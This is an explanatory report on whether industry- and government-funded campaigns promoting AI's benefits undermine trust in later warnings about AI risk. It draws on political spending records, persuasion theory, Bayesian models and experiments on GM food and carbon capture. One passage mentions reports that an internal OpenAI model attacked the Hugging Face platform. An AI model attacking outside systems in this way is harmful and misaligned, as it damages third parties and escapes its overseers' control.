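# Do campaigns to promote AI's benefits weaken public trust in later warnings about its risks?

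## The question and the AI campaigns behind it

Since 2025, AI companies, their investors and some governments have spent heavily to persuade the public that AI is beneficial and, in many cases, that strict rules would hold it back. Some of the same people and institutions also warn that AI could cause serious harm. It is unclear whether hearing about AI's benefits from a paid campaign makes people less willing to believe a later warning about its dangers. Much of the evidence comes from food, medicines and nuclear power, where similar questions arose earlier.

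A *benefit-promotion campaign* is organized, usually paid, communication meant to make the public more aware of a technology's benefits and less supportive of restrictions on it. The *promoter* is the company, industry group or government body that runs it. A *risk warning* is a public statement that a technology may cause serious harm, whoever makes it. *Source credibility* is how far an audience thinks a speaker knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness). People may judge the two differently, for example by accepting that an AI company understands its own systems better than any outsider but doubting that it will describe them candidly. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction about the technology itself, between confidence in the intentions behind AI and confidence that the systems work.

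### The industry's campaigns

The largest American effort is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with $100 million. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI search company Perplexity, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million …* (2025). The founders said they would oppose policies that "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world" and the politicians who support those policies.

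In the fall of 2025 the network expanded beyond elections by adding a nonprofit advocacy arm, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. The group intended to spend at least $10 million on issue advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. A $10 million campaign followed in November, with television, digital and social media ads and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week. It sought a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to a CNBC story preserved by Newsio as *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*.

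Build American AI also ran a campaign that paid influencers to praise American AI and to present China's progress as a danger to jobs, privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relayed an investigation by WIRED. In November 2026, Model Republic, a publication of the advocacy group the Midas Project, published a wider investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* It concluded that someone had likely paid more than 80 influencers on X to share a series of largely pro-industry articles. One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI. For most of the others, the evidence of payment is tracking links that appear to belong to a marketing firm, Urban Legend, which declined to comment. Viewers who do not know who paid for a post cannot hold it against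 the payer until somebody reveals the arrangement.

By August 2026 the nonprofit had about $50 million and faced local opposition to data centers, the large computing facilities that run AI. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* described a campaign beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, with paid advertising, grassroots work and research. Ecarma's *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (2026) quoted one of the group's blunter posts, which began "Data centers are not evil" and then described them as providers of jobs and services. The August announcement was more accommodating, promising to protect families and the environment, and the group praised Texas for making companies pay for what they consume. These statements go part of the way toward a *two-sided message*, which states both the benefits of something and its risks or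 uncertainties.

Spending totals are a poor measure of how much promotion of AI's benefits people saw. In the spring of 2026, Leading the Future and its nonprofit planned to spend $140 million on the midterms, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. After the vote, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. That total includes Public First, a rival network with significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, which wants stronger safeguards. Super PACs also spend on candidates, often with appeals that have little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In one, a Leading the Future affiliate recommended a Utah Democrat because he "fought back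 against MAGA"; another ad praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior."

The spending was also very uneven. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million into a single Manhattan contest. They fought there over Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Bores lost, but pro-AI super PACs overall struggled to turn money into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Election results are a poor guide to whether the campaigns weaken trust in later warnings, because a vote against an industry's preferred candidate does not show whom the voter would believe about a risk.

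Little seems to have come of a second $100 million effort. Bloomberg's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported the launch in March of the Innovation Council, led by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. The group planned to support candidates who favored deregulation and oppose those who wanted stricter rules, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* reported finding no election spending and no ads on Meta or Google, only social media posts and a YouTube video with 15 views. A spokesperson replied that earlier reporting on the group's spending remained accurate. In November, Hashim's *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (2026) reported that the money had never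 materialized, although the group had registered a lobbyist and sponsored a policy event.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, focused more on individual states. It funded super PACs concerned with AI policy in Texas and California, and it joined Google in backing another for California's legislative races, NPR reported in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

### Governments as promoters

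President Trump did not campaign on AI (Semafor, *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*), but his administration has since become one of its main advocates. Much of its recent messaging has been about people who warn about AI. In September 2026 Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" in what *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) described as a war on AI "doomers." Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials were using internet memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on reducing AI risk.

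At a summit in June 2026, the British government announced more than £200 million to help companies adopt AI, aiming to make Britain the fastest adopter in the G7. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* lists support for businesses, training schemes and a joint statement with Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said AI could transform lives for the better, "but only if everyone gets a stake in it." Most of the money pays for programs rather than advertising, so the plan promotes AI's benefits only in a loose sense. But it publicly commits ministers to the view that people should use AI more, which could matter if they later have to tell people to be careful.

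### Selling benefits, attacking rules and attacking critics

These campaigns combine several messages that could affect trust in a later warning in different ways. Build American AI, for example, promotes a benefit when it describes data centers as a source of jobs. That claim isn't about safety, but it may still make AI seem safer through the *affect heuristic*, psychologists' term for judging risk and benefit by one overall feeling. Promoters go further, into *over-reassurance*, when they tell the public that something is safe with more certainty than the evidence allows.

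People can argue against AI regulation without discussing whether AI is dangerous. An early ad against Bores said that state laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork," NPR reported. Someone could agree with this and still think AI is extremely dangerous. Bores himself told CNBC that the country should eventually have a federal standard, but he objected to stopping the states before Congress had acted.

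Attacks on critics bear most directly on later warnings because they give people a reason to dismiss a speaker in advance. The leaders of Leading the Future told Axios that, besides highlighting AI's opportunities, they would "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups." In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that "propaganda money" from the funder Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he cited as evidence polling in which far more people in China than in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the polling cannot show that the funding caused the gap. But attacking critics in advance resembles *inoculation*, in which people encounter a weakened form of an opposing argument together with a rebuttal, so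 that they resist the argument when they meet it later.

The definition of a benefit-promotion campaign excludes ordinary product advertising. A company advertising a chatbot wants customers and doesn't need to change anyone's mind about legislation. In practice, the boundary is blurry. According to Axios, Leading the Future believes that wider use of AI, including app downloads, helps counter "AI-doomer" sentiment. The Tony Blair Institute found that people in Britain who use AI weekly were much less likely than non-users to see it as a risk to society, but it also noted that people who already trust AI use it more.

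### Who gives the later warning

Whether promotion damages a warning may depend on who gives it. The most direct case is a promoter who later warns about its own technology. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, a claim that spread quickly among Trump's supporters, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). Such a statement can look like a *warning against interest*, one that appears to put something of the speaker's at risk, such as sales, a job or shares. It can also look self-serving. When AI companies called in the fall of 2026 for the government to coordinate a slowdown, Sacks warned of "regulatory capture," Hashim reported, meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic is even harder to classify because it sells AI while funding a group that campaigns for safeguards.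 That group's nonprofit, Public First Action, launched a $15 million project in July 2026 to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia described in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026). People may not keep track of which company paid for which message.

An employee who leaves has inside knowledge and has given up a salary, which ought to make them seem both informed and sincere. But people can still question their motives. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and set off a new round of calls for AI reform, Sacks suggested that the resignation had been "orchestrated," according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. People who accept this will assume the former employee is still speaking for the company.

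Governments face a harder version of the promoter's problem because people may have to act quickly on an official warning. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was concerned about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector, while a White House colleague was pressing to override state AI laws. If the Treasury had to warn the public about such a risk, it would be doing so after President Trump had told people that alarm about AI was a hoax.

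Independent scientists have not run campaigns to promote AI, but Leading the Future set out partly to counter the arguments of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent researchers who have warned about more powerful AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. Scientists like these could lose credibility through direct attacks or through *spillover*, in which distrust earned by one speaker spreads to others. Spillover could occur, for instance, if people come to regard everyone who works on AI as part of the same industry.

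### Disbelief, distrust and overreaction

"Weakened trust" can refer to at least three results. People may disbelieve the warning, thinking the danger is invented or exaggerated. They may believe the warning but distrust the promoter for praising something dangerous. Or they may overreact, by fearing more than the warning justifies or by giving up safe uses of the technology.

A warning has failed to get through only if people disbelieve it, but a survey question about trust in AI companies may not distinguish disbelief in the warning from distrust of the promoter. There are hints that distrust of the promoter is common. Explaining the 2026 backlash, Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the public despised the data center buildout and AI systems that "say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all." On his account, people heard the industry's warnings and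 turned against the industry. Claypool is a critic of corporate political spending, and his remark is an interpretation rather than a measurement. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, according to Stan, but those votes could reflect belief in AI's dangers, dislike of the companies or worry about electricity bills.

Overreaction is hard to identify because identifying it requires a view of how large the danger is. The Tony Blair Institute points to Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which it blames for higher electricity prices and greater use of fossil fuels. Someone who considered the plants unsafe would call the same decision proportionate. The *trust asymmetry* hypothesis holds that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it, and that people believe bad news more readily. If this is right, overreaction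 and distrust of promoters would be more likely, and disbelief in warnings less likely.

### What a decisive study would have to measure

No known study has shown people a real campaign promoting AI's benefits and then measured how they respond to a later warning. Researchers running such a study would first ask participants how dangerous they think AI is and how much they trust each speaker who might deliver the warning, with separate questions about expertise and honesty. They would then randomly assign participants to see either the campaign's actual advertisements or unrelated ones. Ideally, different groups would see the messages about benefits, the arguments against regulation and the attacks on critics. The researchers would measure trust again, wait some weeks, and then give half of each group a warning, in identical words but from different speakers. Finally, they would ask everyone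 about the danger, the speaker and what they intended to do.

Researchers must give the warning to only half of each group to separate the campaign's effect on concern from its effect on the response to the warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warning raises the share of people who consider a danger serious from 40 to 55 percent among those who saw no campaign, and from 35 to 42 percent among those who saw one. The campaign has then lowered concern by 5 points before any warning and cut the warning's effect from 15 points to 7. The study is meant to measure this 8-point reduction. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of this difference is twice that of the warning's average effect, so researchers would need four times as many participants to detect an effect of the same size.

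Alternatively, researchers could compare people in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin with people in similar states that the data center ads had not yet reached. But Build American AI did not choose those states at random, and their residents may already have held unusually strong views. Researchers would also have to find out what people saw and what they took from it. NPR found that the many messages for and against Bores seemed mainly to have made him better known.

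## Why promotion might weaken a later warning, and why it might strengthen it

Theories of persuasion and risk give reasons to expect either result. Promotion could make people doubt everything the promoter says later, give them arguments against critics, or leave them feeling that AI is safe. It could also make a warning more striking, because people don't expect a company that promotes AI to call it dangerous. Several of these effects could occur at once, and some apply only to certain speakers.

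### How promotion could weaken a warning

The simplest way promotion might weaken a later warning is by making the company seem less trustworthy. People notice that the company profits when the public likes AI, conclude that it says whatever is good for business, and judge its later warnings the same way. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, expect people to see a company as biased toward any product that makes it money. Trust should fall most if the campaign gave assurances about safety, because a later warning would then imply that the company had been either mistaken or hiding something. A warning about cyberattacks would not contradict an ad about data center jobs in this way.

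Eiser and White also treat trust in experts and risk managers as trust in a role more than in a person. If they are right, one AI executive's loss of credibility could easily reduce trust in other executives.

The damage may fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951) described people who at first discount a claim from an untrustworthy source but later remember it without connecting it to that source. This could make a warning about a slow-moving danger more persuasive over time, but not one that people must act on within days. It could equally make the promotion more persuasive, since someone who dismissed a paid influencer's praise of AI might later recall only the praise.

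Campaigns that attack critics could work through inoculation, by giving people a reply to an argument before they hear it in full. President Trump's description of AI fears as a hoax is a crude version, since it answers no particular argument. Inoculation should work best against arguments the campaign has already rebutted and less well against dangers nobody has mentioned. It should protect existing opinions more easily than it creates new ones, so it should have the most effect on people who already like AI.

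Inoculation can work without distrust of the promoter, and it probably works better when people trust the promoter enough to accept its rebuttals. If a company spends a year explaining why fears of AI are exaggerated and then announces that one of them is justified, it has to overcome the counterarguments it taught its audience.

The affect heuristic could weaken a warning without changing anyone's opinion of the speaker. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, propose that people attach good and bad feelings to their mental images of things and consult those feelings instead of weighing risks and benefits separately. People who hear that AI is useful may therefore judge it safer. This is a poor inference, because Finucane and colleagues point out that risk and benefit tend to rise together in practice, since societies usually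 ban dangerous things that do little good.

People should rely on this shortcut more when they are short of time, as they often are when they see an ad. It should also work in reverse, so that a frightening warning makes AI seem less useful as well as more dangerous. Finucane and colleagues considered another explanation for such patterns, which is that people asked about risk report an overall balance of risk and benefit. If so, promotion could lower the risk ratings in a survey without changing how dangerous people believe AI is.

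Finally, people may take the warning for another advertisement. Friestad and Wright (1994) describe in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* how people use what they know about persuaders' goals and tactics to cope with attempts to persuade them. A heavy campaign could give the public a lot of practice at this. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction helps to justify the enormous investment in AI: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." On this reading, a more frightening warning promotes AI more effectively.

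Serazio writes that the risks can be real and that talking about them can still help to sell the product, whether or not the speaker intends it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes several versions of the suspicion and rejects them. Some critics think the companies are exaggerating their products' power, others that they want to distract from present harms, and others that they want rules that only large, well-connected firms could meet. These suspicions should have different effects. People who suspect exaggeration have a reason to disbelieve the warning, while people who suspect that companies want favorable rules can believe that the companies are exploiting a real danger, and so accept the warning but oppose the rules.

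Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb." The point about timing is a good answer to the charge that the fears began as advertising, but a weaker one to Serazio, whose argument allows that a sincere belief can become commercially useful.

### How promotion could strengthen a warning

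Promotion might also strengthen a later warning by making it seem to go against the speaker's own interest. The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken developed the main theory of why such statements persuade, which Wood details in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). According to the theory, listeners use what they know about the speaker and the situation to predict what the speaker will say. After the speech, they ask themselves why the speaker said it. If the speech matches their prediction, they attribute it to the speaker's background or circumstances and discount the possibility that the facts explain it. If it contradicts their prediction, they see the facts as the likelier explanation, and the speech should persuade them more.

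In one of their scenarios, a mayoral candidate urges a town to make its main employer clean up its waste quickly, despite the financial risk to the company. Listeners can attribute his position to his past if he has worked with environmentalists. If he has worked with industry, they need another explanation, and an obvious one is that the river is in danger.

The theory distinguishes two kinds of bias that listeners might expect from a speaker. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* has a distorted view of the facts, so listeners may think he is sincere but wrong. A speaker with a *reporting bias* knows the facts but has a reason not to report them accurately, so listeners think he is insincere. Listeners would suspect the candidate of reporting bias if he gave his speech to environmentalists, but not if he gave it to the company's workers.

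An AI executive who warns about AI could overcome both suspicions, at least among people who expect executives to be enthusiasts who want to sell AI. But people who believe that Anthropic's staff reinforce one another's fears will suspect a knowledge bias, and people who think investors reward talk of danger will suspect a reporting bias. A campaign helps a later warning only if it leads people to expect the promoter to deny the danger.

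Wood also predicted that when a speaker takes a position very far from the listener's own, the listener may refuse to accept that the facts explain that position and look for a hidden bias instead, even when the source is a surprising one. A company that has persuaded people that AI is harmless might therefore find them more receptive to a warning about fraud than to one about extinction.

People disagree about whether speakers lose anything by giving a warning. *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports several views from a discussion among TechCrunch editors. Anthony Ha thought Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, differed from executives who talk about risk, because Coxon had given up his job over his views. Kirsten Korosec suggested that a severe warning would normally lower a company's valuation but might raise an AI company's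 by showing how capable its models are. Sean O'Kane thought the recent incidents, such as an internal OpenAI model attacking the AI platform Hugging Face, gave the impression that the companies were not fully in control of their models, and did not look like polished publicity.

Fear of looking biased can also motivate a warning. *Political Correctness* presents an economic model of an adviser who wants the same thing as the person she advises but worries about seeming biased. She therefore has a reason to recommend against the side people suspect her of favoring, even when she believes that side is right. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. An AI company worried about seeming too favorable to AI could similarly warn about doubtful dangers to appear balanced, and an audience that understood this would give its warnings less weight.

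The trust asymmetry hypothesis holds that people believe bad news more readily than good. If so, warnings have an advantage whoever makes them. In Slovic's version, as Eiser and White describe it, trust grows slowly and a single mishap can destroy it. Accidents and lies are definite events that people notice, whereas a day of safe operation at a nuclear plant is hardly an event. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that destroy trust, rather than as a product of public ignorance or irrationality.

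A promoter's warning is bad news about AI and possibly also about the promoter. If the main effect is asymmetry, with bad news counting for more than good, people should believe in the danger more and trust the promoter less, especially if they conclude that it knew earlier. But Eiser and White propose a competing tendency, in which people accept news that fits their existing attitudes and explain away news that doesn't. A successful campaign would then make good news about AI easier to believe and bad news harder to believe. Where the public already dislikes AI, both tendencies would make the warning more believable.

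### How the perceived motive changes the result

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how much depends on the motive people see behind a warning. Suppose an audience gives some hazard a 10% chance of being real. It expects the company to warn with probability 0.30 if the hazard is real (the hit rate) and 0.02 if it is not (the false-alarm rate). The probability that the hazard is real, given a warning, is then:

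(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.030 / 0.048 = 62.5%

In whole numbers, 100 out of 1,000 such hazards are real, and the company warns about 30 of them. It also warns about 18 of the 900 that are not real, so 30 of its 48 warnings, or 62.5%, are correct.

Now suppose people think fear helps the company sell its products, so they expect it to warn about 20% of hazards that are not real. The hit rate is still 0.30, but there are 180 false alarms for every 30 correct warnings, so a warning raises belief that the hazard is real only from 10% to 14.3%. If people think the company says whatever suits it, they expect it to warn equally often whether or not a hazard is real, and a warning leaves their belief at 10%.

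The audience whose belief rises to 62.5% has limited trust in the company and expects it to stay silent about 70% of real hazards. It finds the warning convincing because it can think of few reasons for the company to invent one. A warning would still raise belief to 62.5% if people thought the company was ten times less likely to issue one, with a hit rate of 0.03 and a false-alarm rate of 0.002. Under Bayes' rule, the change in belief depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 15 in both cases. The ratio is 1.5 when people think fear sells, so a warning raises their belief much less.

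When people expect a speaker to hide problems, its warning can tell them more than a neutral speaker's would, though its reassurance tells them little. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this idea, which comes from the political scientist Randall Calvert, to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If a neutral expert warns about 80% of real hazards and 20% of unreal ones, a warning from that expert raises belief in the hazard from 10% to only 31%, compared with 62.5% for the reluctant company's warning. The expert's silence lowers belief to 2.7%, while the company's lowers it only to 7.4%.

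Models that reduce trust to a single number can't represent a company that hides real dangers but rarely makes them up. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes one such model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a speaker is equally reliable whatever the facts are. A warning from a speaker with a reliability of 0.7 would raise belief in a hazard from 10% to about 21%. At 0.5 the warning would have no effect, and below 0.5 it would make people think the hazard less likely. Listeners in the model lower their estimate of a speaker's reliability when they hear something they consider improbable, so a campaign that convinces people AI is safe could also reduce their trust in anyone who warns about it.

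Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, offer a more flexible model. Their listener trusts the official account of how a speaker behaves only to some degree, and also has an alternative account in mind. The listener judges a message by a weighted average of the two:

expected probability of the message = *t* × (probability on the official account) + (1 − *t*) × (probability on the alternative account)

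Here *t* is the degree of trust, from 0 to 1, and the listener applies the formula once for a real hazard and once for an unreal one. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the company is candid, meaning that it warns at the original rates of 0.30 for a real hazard and 0.02 for an unreal one. If they expect a company that is not candid never to warn, a warning raises their belief to 62.5%, the same as if they trusted the company completely, because only a candid company would have spoken. If they expect a company that is not candid to warn 30% of the time whatever the facts, belief reaches only 17%. Trust in the company before the warning is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what people expect a company that is not candid to do.

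In Noor and Yang's model, a warning can also be so surprising that it becomes less persuasive. Their example is a work acquaintance who emails to ask for money, a request so unusual that the recipient suspects a scam. Suppose people see a 10% chance that the company is using fear to sell, in which case it would warn 20% of the time regardless of the facts. If they otherwise expect the original rates, a warning raises belief to 46%. If they otherwise expect the very secretive company's rates of 0.03 and 0.002, it raises belief to only 19%. When a company almost never admits to problems, even a small suspicion of an ulterior motive becomes a more likely explanation for its warning. So relentless promotion could make a warning more persuasive to people who see no ulterior motive and less persuasive to people who do.

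Mechanisms that change how people feel about AI alter their starting belief in the risk. If the affect heuristic halves that belief from 10% to 5%, a warning at the original rates raises it to 44% instead of 62.5%. The warning is equally informative in both cases, because it multiplies the odds by 15, but fewer people may end up worried enough to act. Attacks on critics' motives change the rates instead. Someone who accepts that a funder has paid scientists to spread alarm will expect more false alarms from them.

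People also form these expectations from a speaker's record. Eiser and White suggest that people informally track a speaker's correct warnings, missed dangers, false alarms and correct all-clears, and how open the speaker was about each. Eiser and White expect people to forgive false alarms about technological hazards more readily than missed dangers, though not indefinitely. The record of warnings about AI is long but ambiguous. Serazio notes that prominent figures called for a pause on more powerful systems in March 2023, in terms much like those of warnings in 2026. Some people will count the 2023 call as a false alarm because no catastrophe followed. Others will think the danger was always supposed to come later, and nothing that has happened so far can show who is right.

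The table shows how each mechanism would affect a warning if it operated alone. "Government" means a government that has itself promoted AI.

| Mechanism | Promoter | Former employee | Government | Independent scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost trustworthiness | Weaker, especially after assurances about safety | Weaker if people still link the speaker to the company | Weaker, especially after assurances about safety | Little change unless distrust spills over |
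| Inoculation | Weaker if the warning uses arguments the promoter has rebutted | Weaker if the campaign has attacked people who leave | Weaker if the warning uses arguments it has dismissed | Weaker, as critics are the main target |
| Affect heuristic | Less concern before and after the warning | Same | Same | Same |
| Warning taken for a sales pitch | Weaker, perhaps more so for extreme dangers | Weaker if people think the company arranged the departure | Little change unless people think it is helping the industry | Little change unless people think the industry pays the speaker |
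| Warning against interest | Stronger if the warning seems costly | Stronger if people believe the speaker gave up pay or a career | Stronger if the warning contradicts its own policy | Little change, as promotion does not alter what the speaker stands to lose |
| Trust asymmetry | Danger more believable, but promoter less trusted | Danger more believable | Danger more believable, but government less trusted | Danger more believable |

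## Experiments on promotional messages

Most of the relevant experiments concern genetically modified (GM) food or carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and stores it underground. Companies wanted the public to accept these technologies, but many people in Europe did not. Promotion seldom made participants much more favorable to the technology. It is harder to tell whether it lowered trust in the promoter, because few researchers measured trust in a way that could detect a fall.

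### Information about genetically modified food

Scholderer and Frewer (2003), in *The biotechnology communication paradox*, tested several kinds of material on 1,650 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain. Scholderer (2004), in *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*, describes the procedure. Interviewers approached shoppers in malls in summer 1999 and turned away anyone who gave gene technology in food the worst possible rating on all three opening questions. The remaining shoppers looked at four beers or four yoghurts, one labeled as genetically modified. The GM beer was cheap and took less energy to brew, and the GM yoghurt was fat-free and smooth without artificial additives.

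Some shoppers also received a glossy brochure with the main arguments for and against GM food. Others received a page about the GM product and its benefits, or, in Denmark and Germany, saw print advertisements for it. A control group saw only the labeled products.

None of the materials changed attitudes toward GM food, but all of them made people less likely to choose the GM product over its three competitors. In the control group, 20.3% chose it, compared with 13.3% to 15.0% in the other groups.

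The balanced brochure put people off the GM product about as much as the advertisements did, which suggests the effect was not a backlash against promotion. Scholderer and Frewer think that any material on the subject reminded people of an opinion they already held, and that people then chose accordingly. An AI campaign could similarly prompt people who dislike AI to act on that dislike, without changing what they think of AI or of the company behind the ads.

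The researchers also varied who appeared to have written the brochure and the product page. Each copy named a fictitious European industry association, a fictitious European consumers' association or the European Commission. About 1,200 people then rated the source's expertise and trustworthiness. Their earlier opinion of GM food explained 3% to 8% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the country and the rating, while the identity of the source explained 2% to 5%.

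Scholderer calls this a boomerang effect and warns that consumer organizations could lose credibility by joining a campaign for GM food. But the study could not have detected a fall in trust, because the control group had no source to rate and nobody rated the sources before reading the material. It shows only that people who disliked GM food thought less of the source informing them about it.

Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, also concluded that people's attitudes to GM food shaped their trust in the source of the information, rather than the reverse. If so, people may distrust a promoter mostly because they dislike the technology, and a campaign that doesn't change their opinion of the technology might have little effect on their trust in the promoter.

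Miles and Frewer (2002), whose work Scholderer reviews, came closer to measuring a change in trust. They gave some of their 1,150 participants in Italy, Norway and Britain a page about new ways of tracing GM ingredients through the food chain, and gave the rest nothing. The page had no detectable effect on trust, or on how risky, beneficial or controllable people thought GM food was. But it described oversight of GM food without arguing for the food's benefits, so it was at most a mild form of promotion.

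### Saying why the company is investing

A company that invests in carbon capture can say that it wants to protect the climate or that it wants to make money. Protecting the climate is the more attractive reason, but people may not believe it. Terwel's *Origins and consequences of public trust* (2009) reports a survey of the Dutch public in which people trusted environmental groups more than industrial companies, although they considered the two equally competent. They trusted the environmental groups more because they thought these groups cared about public health and nature, while the companies cared about profit and image.

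Terwel then ran an experiment in which students read an environmental or an economic argument for carbon capture, from environmental groups or companies. The companies earned more trust with the economic argument, because students thought it more honest. In another experiment, companies that gave one argument of each kind avoided the loss of trust that came with purely environmental arguments. By this logic, an AI company that talks only about curing diseases would earn more trust if it also mentioned that it expects to make money.

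De Vries and colleagues (2015) reported a similar and very large effect on suspicions of greenwashing, or pretending to be more environmentally friendly than one is. In three experiments, students read about a fictitious oil company that said it was investing in carbon capture either for the environment or for profit. On a seven-point scale, suspicion averaged between 4.96 and 5.50 when the company cited the environment and between 3.43 and 3.65 when it cited profit. The differences were roughly 1.0 to 1.4 standard deviations, but the three experiments together had only 157 participants after exclusions.

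A larger replication, *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited* (Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad, 2024), did not reproduce this result. It repeated the second experiment as part of a study of 516 people in Norway. Suspicion averaged 4.30 when the oil company cited the environment and 4.41 when it cited profit. The difference was -0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.38 to 0.21, compared with 0.98 in the original experiment. Participants also liked the company more when it cited the environment, rating it 4.51 out of 7, compared with 4.12 when it cited profit. They reacted similarly to a construction company investing in cleaner concrete.

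The original result may have been a fluke of small samples. Løhre and colleagues also point out that the Dutch data date from 2010, when a plan to store carbon dioxide at the town of Barendrecht was causing a public dispute, and that Norwegians may think better of oil companies. However, the Norwegians' suspicion was above the middle of the scale whatever reason the company gave, so they were not especially trusting. If a live dispute makes people attentive to motives, AI in 2026 is more like Barendrecht than Norway. This explanation for the disagreement between the studies is speculative, and the larger and better study found no penalty for citing a noble motive. The replication did not repeat Terwel's experiments, which measured trust rather than greenwashing, but it gives a reason to be cautious about them.

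### Noticing that a message is slanted

Promoters can also lose credibility by leaving things out. *Pitfalls in the communication about CO2 capture and storage* (De Vries, 2014) describes two experiments on this, which De Vries later published with Terwel and Naomi Ellemers. In one, 120 students at Leiden University read a mock article on carbon capture attributed to the Dutch news agency ANP. Of the five versions, one mentioned only the climate benefit and one only the danger of acidifying groundwater. Two mentioned both but stressed one of them, and the last gave them equal weight.

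Students found all four slanted versions about equally manipulative, whether they leaned for or against the technology. Average ratings for these versions ranged from 4.93 to 5.15 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.83 for the balanced one. The balanced version scored more than one standard deviation lower than the article that mentioned only the benefit. A one-sided warning about AI might therefore arouse as much suspicion as a one-sided advertisement.

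However, the scale measures perceived bias, which is narrower than distrust. Students were asked whether they had heard only one side of the story, whether the information was biased or partial, and whether the article kept information from them. Those who answered yes after reading a slanted article were describing it correctly, and they might still believe the same source the next time.

In the other experiment, 139 students read either a balanced article or one that mentioned both sides but favored carbon capture. The article came from a news agency or from an oil and gas company that was investing in the technology. Students rated how manipulative the article was and how legitimate they found its way of describing the issue. The table combines two balanced versions that differed only in which argument came first.

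| Average rating | News agency, balanced | News agency, slanted | Oil and gas company, balanced | Oil and gas company, slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative (1 to 7) | 3.23 | 4.60 | 4.00 | 4.92 |
| Legitimate (1 to 9) | 6.82 | 5.50 | 6.06 | 5.70 |

Slanting the article lowered the news agency's legitimacy score by 1.3 points and the company's by only about 0.4, a drop too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. De Vries attributes the difference to expectations. Before reading anything, students had said they expected more manipulation from oil and gas companies than from news agencies. The evidence for the difference is weak, because the p-value was 0.04 and only 23 or 24 students read each version from each source.

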